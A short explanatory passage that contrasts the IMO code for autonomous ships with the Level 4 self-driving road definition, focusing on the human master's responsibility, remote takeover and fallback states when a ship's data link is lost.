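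The IMO code differs most from the Level 4 road definition in the role it gives people. A human master, on board or ashore, must be responsible for every ship, and the crew or remote operators should always be able and prepared to take over. A Level 4 vehicle cannot depend on a person taking over. A ship whose only operators are ashore cannot depend on it either when its data link fails, so IMO also calls for measures to deal with a lost connection, including entering a fallback state when necessary. Until someone restores the link or boards the ship, its safety depends on choices its designers made in advance.
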